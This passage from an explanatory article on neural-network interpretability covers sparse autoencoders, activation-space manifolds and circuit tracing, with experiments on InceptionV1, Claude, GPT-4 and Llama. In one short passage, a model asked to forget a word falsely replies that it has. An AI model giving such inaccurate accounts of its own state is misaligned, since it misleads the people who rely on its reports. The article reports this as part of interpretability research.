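|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| Subtract 2, set negatives to zero | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 3, 2) |
| Keep the two largest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (2, 5, 4) |

Both methods pick out the right two features, but subtraction also weakens them. Because of the penalty, training favours the weakened strengths even though they are wrong. At λ = 4, the true strengths reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their loss is just the penalty, 4 × (6 + 3) = 36. The weakened strengths have a penalty of 4 × (4 + 1) = 20 and a squared error of 8, for a total loss of 28.

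In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest readings. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. Its drawback is that every image gets exactly K features, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street. Several other variants, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys, differ mainly in how they determine whether a feature is active.

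| Variant | A feature is active if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | its reading is above zero | shrinks strengths |
| Gated | a separate calculation switches it on | separates "whether" from "how strongly" |
| TopK | it is among the K largest for this input | fixes the number of active features |
| BatchTopK | it is among the largest in a whole batch of inputs | lets complicated inputs use more features |
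| JumpReLU | it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | leaves strengths above the threshold unchanged |

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the share of variance explained. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always predicting the layer's average activations, and 100% means perfect reconstruction. The variant that does best on this measure isn't necessarily best on others. For the small language model Pythia-160M, with about 32 active features, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 90% of variance explained for TopK and 84% for ReLU with a penalty. But when each SAE was retrained from different random starting points, the ReLU version's directions were more consistent, scoring 0.90 against 0.84 for TopK.

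Methods that rely on reconstruction alone also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If floppy ears and grass always appeared together in the training photographs, and in the same proportion, a single ear-and-grass direction would rebuild the activations as well as two separate directions, with fewer features.

### From InceptionV1 to GPT-4

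Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network in which Olah's team had found the cat-and-car neuron. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. In the layer with the curve detectors, the SAE covered only the branch that contains most of them. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 channels, and the SAE had 768 features, eight for each channel in the branch.

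Some of these features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron was tuned to, filling gaps in a family of detectors that had seemed complete. The dictionary also split neurons that combined several things into separate features. One neuron responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE represented it with one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

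A neuron for "double curves" was more likely to be a case of superposition, because it responded to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty, the leftover weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests that the leftover was a flaw in the SAE. But a higher penalty favours the description that needs the least total strength, which may not be the one that the next layer uses. Gorton called the work a very early report, and it relies on examples instead of a reconstruction score. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that many features were spread over several branches, so the single-branch dictionaries had missed some.

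In 2024, it was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Many features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also in photographs, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to programming errors, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased this feature's activation while the model was reading correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it far below zero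 on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These interventions used strengths several times greater than any that occur naturally, so they are weaker evidence of the feature's ordinary role than of the effects it can have.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features were just individual neurons. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Random features also scored as easier to interpret than random neurons. This comparison looks less decisive now that Cammarata and others have interpreted neurons with better tools. The correlations still show that features and neurons are different units, but they don't show that neurons are hard to interpret, since a feature built from several interpretable neurons could also correlate weakly with each of them.

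Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They also trained many smaller ones, to find out how the unexplained share of variance depends on the number of features, n, and the number active at once, K. Their fitted formula for GPT-4 was:

unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

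The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 128 active features, the formula gives 28% unexplained for a dictionary of 1 million, 23% for 16 million, and a floor of about 18%. The formula must fail for a large enough dictionary, because one with an entry for every possible activation would have no error, though it would also explain nothing. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that sparse features don't fit. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

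Both of these projects are more than two years old, and public work has since moved towards smaller dictionaries for every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries range from 16,000 to 1 million features. The release also includes SAEs that span several layers, since a feature spread over more than one layer may look incomplete in each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) extends coverage to mixture-of-experts models, using dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features. The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, which is still small compared with Kimi K3.

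### Features in image patches

Vision transformers have an activation vector for every patch of an image, and an SAE can rewrite each vector separately. PatchSAE, an early method of this kind, sorted features by the classes and datasets that activated them, then removed features to see how classification changed.

The patches where a feature is active don't always form a sensible region of the picture. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) study Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, and show a feature for a park bench that is also active on the grass. They grouped nearby patches that attended to one another, and added loss terms that encouraged each feature to cover a whole group and different groups to use different features. In layer 15, the overlap between features and the matching regions rose modestly, from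 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 would be perfect. The variance explained stayed above 99%, so excellent reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that features follow the outlines of objects.

A feature that is active in only one small part of an image may still depend on the rest of it. A feature labelled "dog", for example, could respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole animal. To tell these apart, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, cropped each photograph twice, moving the crop by one patch. The patches where the two crops overlap contain identical pixels, so a feature that depends on a patch's contents should stay active on the same pixels, while one that depends on the wider image may become active elsewhere.

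They applied the test to the final layer of three CLIP models, using dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 features that explained 82% to 90% of the variance. Most features stayed in place, but between 15% and 32% moved a lot. In the smallest model, removing the stable features cut a score for outlining objects from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the mobile ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. Results were similar in other families of vision transformer, including DINOv2. Results for image classification were less consistent, and in one CLIP model, removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. An end-to-middle explanation that highlights the patches where a feature is active may therefore not show where the evidence came from.

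### What a larger dictionary doesn't fix

Understanding a very large model takes more than training a big enough dictionary, because dictionaries do not simply get better as they grow. Better engineering can reduce some problems, such as dead features, which are never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. These made up 2% of the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that were not dead. Gao and colleagues kept the share down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features. They started training with matching encoder and decoder weights, and added a loss term that trained inactive features to reconstruct what the others had missed.

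Rare concepts are harder to capture. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The chance that a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text, and passed 50% at a frequency of roughly one divided by the number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have an even chance of getting its own.

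A dictionary that size for Kimi K3, whose residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, would need 7,168 encoder weights and as many decoder weights for each feature. That comes to about 14 trillion parameters for a single layer, five times as many as the model itself has. Templeton and colleagues likewise thought that finding all the features in every layer of their model would take much more computing power than training the model had.

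The unexplained part of the activations matters more than you would guess from the percentages. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance by a common measure that uses the damage from setting all the activations to zero as its baseline, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction would score well.

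An SAE can also explain a high share of variance by reproducing one unimportant direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few values in the residual stream are enormous. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAE left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but it still explained 99.96% of the total because the remaining variance is so small. Liao and colleagues report their 99% for a closely related model, so that figure may be less impressive than it sounds.

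The dominant direction also made the dictionaries unstable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from another random start. When they handled the dominant direction separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match. Across whole dictionaries, the share was still only 44% to 68%. An unstable feature may still be useful, but it is hard to call it part of the network if a different random start would have produced another one. Stability was also a goal of the Archetypal SAE, a 2025 method for large vision models.

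Features also change as the dictionary grows. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and the loss encourages it. Suppose the activations for a labrador consist of a general dog part with strength 3 and a labrador part with strength 4, at right angles to each other. If the loss penalizes total strength, two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while one feature in the combined direction incurs only 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². With TopK, the combined feature takes up one of the K places instead of two.

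A large enough dictionary may therefore learn a combined feature for each common breed, and the general dog feature may stop activating on labradors. Researchers call this absorption. It is easy to overlook because the dog feature's top-activating examples would still all be dogs, but anyone using the feature to detect dogs would miss the labradors.

Splitting may explain why a larger dictionary is sometimes worse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B. With the same number of features active, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers, which they tentatively attribute to splitting and absorption. For medical images, *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports that a dictionary 32 times as large as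 the layer had fragmented features and many more dead ones, and that 16 times was the best compromise.

### Why researchers still use them

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this and still think that features are the best unit available. Splitting needn't be an error, since "San Francisco" and "Alcatraz" are both reasonable things to have a feature for, and Templeton and colleagues found that the narrower features pointed in similar directions to the broad one. A newer method called Matryoshka trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which should preserve broad features alongside narrow ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. But if broad and narrow features are equally legitimate, the level of detail depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, which makes it harder to say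 that SAEs find *the* features of a network.

The reply about rare concepts is stronger, because a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of others. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A useful dictionary may therefore not need a billion features, but people then have to interpret the combinations as well as the individual features.

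The best argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. A simpler method finds a direction for a known concept by comparing activations with and without it, but the researcher has to choose the concept first. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they raised this feature to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They say they might not have predicted that this feature was involved. They also tried the simpler method on a few cases, but the directions it found were harder to interpret and usually didn't change the model's behaviour as intended. However, they used only a handful of examples per concept, and SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods in practical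 tasks with more data.

Finding the interesting features among the active ones is a separate problem. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Some of the most strongly active features, however, represented only the word "alone" or the "be" in "want to be".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but reports that they are unwieldy for studying transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One experiment therefore averaged the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary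 features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features.

Splitting the San Francisco feature at least has recognisable stopping points, but it is harder to see where splitting should stop for a property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. Gorton's new curve detectors had orientations between those of the old ones, and a larger dictionary could keep adding more in between.

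## The view that curved surfaces in activation space are the right unit

One answer to endless splitting is to treat the whole range of orientations as a single unit. Turning a curve through 360 degrees brings it back to where it started, so if a layer represents similar orientations with similar activations, the activations for all orientations should form a closed loop. Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds, and some argue that an explanation should describe the whole shape.

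### A map of what neurons represent together

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues mapped the space that InceptionV1's neurons jointly represent. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange these sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualization to generate a picture of each average.

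On the map of one middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and open water. The team also made maps comparing two classes. The map for "frying pan" and "wok" had something like noodles on the wok side, which suggested the network partly recognised woks by the food in them. According to OpenAI, adding noodles to the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time.

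The great advantage of an atlas is that it can reveal things researchers didn't suspect in advance, such as noodles. But UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and different settings produce different maps. A path that looks smooth on the map, such as one from a single fruit to many, may not be smooth in the layer itself. Researchers have to work with the activations directly to show that a layer contains a curve.

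### Seven days on a circle

The standard example is the days of the week. Suppose that a layer places them evenly around a circle of radius 1. Counting Monday as 0, day k has the position

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

The two coordinates together identify the day, but neither is enough alone. The first, for example, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The pair also puts neighbouring days close together, including Sunday and Monday.

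An SAE has to rebuild these positions by adding up directions, each with a strength of zero or more. It could use four directions (right, up, left and down) or one for each day.

| Day | Position | Strengths with four directions | Total | Total with one direction per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | right 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | right 0.62, up 0.78 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
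| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | left 0.22, up 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | left 0.90, up 0.43 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | left 0.90, down 0.43 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | left 0.22, down 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | right 0.62, down 0.78 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but training favours the one with seven directions because it penalises total activation strength or limits the number of active features. The researcher then gets a separate feature for each day, and nothing in the list shows that Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday. The order is preserved only in the angles between the directions, which someone labelling features one by one would not see.

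There are only seven days, but some other property might take any position on the circle. A point midway between two of the seven directions would then need a total strength of 1.11. This falls to 1.03 with 14 directions and 1.01 with 28. Each doubling helps less than the last, but there is no number of directions at which it stops helping, so no number is the right one.

### Finding the circle and moving it

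Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle by sorting GPT-2's SAE features into 1,000 groups with similar directions, reconstructing the activations from one group at a time, and inspecting the results. In one reconstruction, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century.

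Any two features can be plotted in a plane, so a two-dimensional shape must meet a further criterion to count as a single unit. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a shape irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as might be true of different dog breeds. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so the paper scores each group of features by how closely it does.

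They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that word, so the circle carries the information about which day the prompt named.

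A model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing.

### From the calendar to neural geometry

In May 2026, Goodfire began publishing research on what it calls neural geometry. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects examples from many research groups. Language models represent the position of a character in a line of text along a smooth curve. In image models, the arrangement of activations reflects the spatial arrangement of objects, and colours lie on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Goodfire attributes these shapes to structure in the world that training data come from. For example, January and February appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns to predict text places them close together.

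The clearest demonstration uses a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations that represent the car's position form a curve. When the researchers moved the activation along that curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled, or the car jumped somewhere else. Controlling a model by pushing its activations in a fixed direction could cause similar problems.

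Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built a tool that looks for such shapes from the start. Their block-sparse featurizer resembles an SAE, but it groups the directions in its dictionary into blocks and limits how many blocks are active at once. Strengths inside a block can be negative, so a single block with two directions can represent all seven days of the week. Tuesday has strengths 0.62 and 0.78, which give a combined length of √(0.62² + 0.78²) ≈ 1, and the length is the same for every other day. We can therefore tell from the length that a day is present and from the two strengths which day it is.

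They returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and found one block that was active for curves at every orientation. The known neurons, and the features that Gorton added, each respond to only some of those orientations. The block also explained why some of the network's curve neurons respond twice as a curve rotates through a full turn, an old puzzle. It contains a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which those neurons appear to pick up. Cammarata, who defended single neurons four months later, co-wrote the paper.

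The team searched DINOv3, a large vision model, for blocks that respond to lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and found one block that tracked brightness and another that tracked shadow, whatever the object was. The brightness result is weaker evidence for surfaces than the curve result, because the block's length matched the true brightness, and length is a single number that an ordinary feature could also provide.

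### Finding a shape without knowing what to look for

Researchers found most of these shapes by starting with a list they already had, such as days, colours or sun positions, but an auditor of a very large model won't have a list of everything worth checking.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability should take geometric shapes as its basic units, and propose a way to find them. They trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs spread each shape over many overlapping features, each covering part of it, whereas ideally a small, fixed group of features would cover the whole shape. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

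This could explain part of the instability of SAEs. An SAE can cut a loop into slices in many equally good ways, so two training runs may produce different features for it. It also explains why feature labels can miss what the features have in common. Goodfire found a surface of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", which an SAE had divided among 23 features. Their labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and descriptions of triangles.

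To regroup the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each feature was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) for each input, and fitted a model from physics:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j go together or exclude each other. J would be strongly negative for Monday and Tuesday features, which would exclude each other, and close to zero for unrelated features. Grouping features with large positive or negative values of J recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

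That discovery is encouraging, but the method alone can't show that a group of features forms a surface. Features for dog breeds, for example, may also exclude one another even if there is no meaningful path from labrador to poodle. Someone still has to examine the shape and work out what varies along it. Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping unreliable because many features respond to several things, and they call it a workaround until better tools exist.

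Block-sparse featurizers avoid the regrouping. In a test on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an SAE. But the researchers generated the mixtures according to their own hypothesis, so the test shows that the tool works if the hypothesis is right. They also suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, which is a serious limitation because most of the largest models are language models.

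### Are the clean cases typical?

Among the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they had found so few other shapes they could interpret. Their method may have missed some, people may have failed to recognise others, or there may not be many.

The results for DINOv3 suggest that such shapes are common, at least in vision. Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions, but blocks used only about three on average. Blocks of two to four dimensions also took fewer bits to describe the activations than single directions did, counting both the code and the remaining error. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional, though they don't call this a final answer.

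However, a block that uses three dimensions doesn't necessarily represent a curved surface. It could instead hold three ordinary features that often occur together, such as a dog's eyes, nose and ears. A tool that applies the same penalty for one dimension as for sixteen also does little to limit a block to one. The comparison in bits is better evidence because it penalizes extra dimensions.

People who prefer features can accept the circle without giving up much. It lies in a plane spanned by two directions, so the layer's activations can still be a sum of a few simple parts. Engels and colleagues agree that their circle is linear in this sense, and reject only the claim that every part is one-dimensional. SAEs also helped to find the circle. In Mistral 7B, interventions in layer 6 still worked well when they used the plane from a layer 8 SAE, but had almost no effect when they used a circle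 fitted directly to layer 8. Goodfire also says that SAEs remain useful. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to interpret the directions one at a time.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

If the weekday circle is a continuous curve, the points between the days should be meaningful too. Engels and colleagues found hints of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

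Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B represents the time of day as positions between the weekdays on a circle. Stating a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, which suggests that the model does represent the time of day, but not between the weekdays.

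In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation along the line from one of the days towards the centre of the circle. Uncertainty between two days therefore doesn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported smooth changes in the model's output when they moved activations around the circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that this experiment intervened close to the output, where the model has little computation left to do. When they intervened in layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

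Seven separate features, together with their order, may describe weekdays better than a ring does. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are already discrete, so the result may not extend to colour or other continuous properties. The curve detectors and the car in the valley remain better examples of the manifold view than the weekday ring, which is its most famous example.

A curved shape can also exist in a model's activations without the model using it to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, another Goodfire project, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by going six steps around the circle of months. August is month 8, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from the month question into an unrelated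 sum, the model often answered 14.

The addition uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 compute the sum, and the circle for the resulting month becomes detectable only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, since moving a day or month around its circle changes one of the numbers being added. But the addition could not have been discovered from the circle of months alone, so Feucht and colleagues had to follow the information from one layer to the next.

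## The view that circuits across layers are the right unit

Labeling every unit correctly would not explain how a network works. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares the labels to variable names such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" in a program whose actual code is missing. To learn how the network gets from wheels to cars, we also have to read the connections between units, and a circuit includes both the units and their connections.

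A circuit is made of smaller units, and this view doesn't settle whether those units should be neurons, features or surfaces. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can tell them apart by looking at the weight.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also read the weights that connect earlier neurons, including detectors for windows and wheels, to InceptionV1's car neuron. The connection between two neurons is a small grid with one weight for each relative position. These weights make the car neuron respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

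An invented version with only two positions shows how to read such weights:

| | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +2 |

A car has windows above wheels, so it scores 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car scores −1 − 1 = −2, which the network sets to zero. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so it scores 2. The weights show that the neuron's score depends on how the parts are arranged, which the labels "window", "wheel" and "car" don't show.

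Another circuit detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, the network has separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Neurons in later layers respond to heads facing either way. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The team studying curve detectors went further and set all the weights by hand, based on their account of how the circuit worked. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that the account covers the main mechanism, although the original circuit also has many small weights whose role the team didn't understand.

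Reading weights is much harder in a transformer, where the residual stream connects every unit to every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) computed such connections between features of an 18-layer language model. Many of the strongest connections for a feature that makes the model name a game led to features with no clear relation to games. A strong connection has no effect if the two features are never active together. The connections made more sense when the team looked only at features active on addition problems. For most other questions, researchers instead trace what happens on a particular input.

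### Tracing a unit in both directions

Activation patching swaps activations between two prompts, as in the example with the capitals of France and Italy, but one unit at a time. A common test sentence is "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", where the right answer is "Mary". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John".
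2. Run it on a version in which Mary gives the mango, and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one unit's activation with the saved one.
4. Record how far the gap between the two names shrinks or reverses, and repeat for other units.

If the gap falls from 3 to 1, the unit carries much of the information about who gave the mango. The researcher can trace a middle unit back towards the input by patching earlier units and measuring the effect on the middle unit instead of on the answer. To test a single connection, the researcher lets only the later unit receive the changed activation.

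Testing connections one by one is slow. Two layers with 512 units each have 262,144 possible connections, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of them from gradients:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient of the score

This takes only a few runs but, like simple attribution, it treats the network as linear.

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), the standard techniques still located important components in a model of this size, but the team only partly understood what those components represented.

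Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues developed for image classifiers, leaves the activations alone and divides up the output:

1. Run a photograph through the network and take the class score, say 10 for "labrador", as the relevance to be shared out.
2. Work backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays at 10.
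3. Stop at a middle layer and read off each channel's share. A floppy-ear channel might have 6.
4. Set the other channels' relevance to zero and continue to the pixels.

The ear unit accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and this share describes the path from the unit to the output. The heat map describes the path from the input to the unit by showing which pixels provided evidence for an ear.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) object that such methods explain single images rather than whole classes and ignore superposition. If a channel responds to both ears and car bonnets, its relevance doesn't show which of the two mattered. They also cite evidence that heat maps of this general kind can be sensitive to tiny changes in the image but not to changes in the model.

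### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combined tracing with learned features. Their method first builds a "replacement model" that is easier to read than the original, then draws a graph of how its features affect one another on one prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the feed-forward steps add to the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.
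2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps.
3. For the chosen prompt, copy the original model's attention patterns and scaling factors, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The replacement now produces exactly the same output as the original.
4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. With attention fixed, these effects simply add up to the later feature's input.
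5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
6. Label the remaining features, and group those that play the same part.
7. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a shortcut that bypassed the Texas features.

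The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model's answer depended on its representation of Texas, not just that the representation was present. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they required a stronger intervention.

In another example, Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended it with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder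 may lack features for some of the words.

In Haiku, one path computed the last digit of 36 + 59 and others estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit still correct. They consider this broadly consistent with other research that describes addition using circles like the ones Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. Researchers who start from different units may therefore find versions of the same computation.

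The method can also be used on models from other developers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for models with downloadable weights, and researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

### Circuits in image models

Kowal and colleagues' Visual Concept Connectome maps a whole class rather than one image. The researcher picks a class, such as "tow truck", and a set of layers, and the method then uses 50 images of the class in three steps:

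1. Divide each image into regions with similar activations, starting at the deepest layer and splitting each region further at earlier layers.
2. At each layer, cluster the regions from all the images. Each cluster counts as a concept.
3. For each pair of concepts in different layers, calculate how often a small push towards the earlier concept would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept.

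If the push helps for 40 out of 50 regions, the connection has a strength of 0.8. The strength measures how consistently one concept contributes to another, but not how much it contributes.

In VGG16, a convolutional network, a concept for wheels and another for asphalt combined into "wheel on the road". The method also helped explain why another network, ResNet50, misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. ResNet50 matched the wheels and handlebars to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background to rickshaw concepts.

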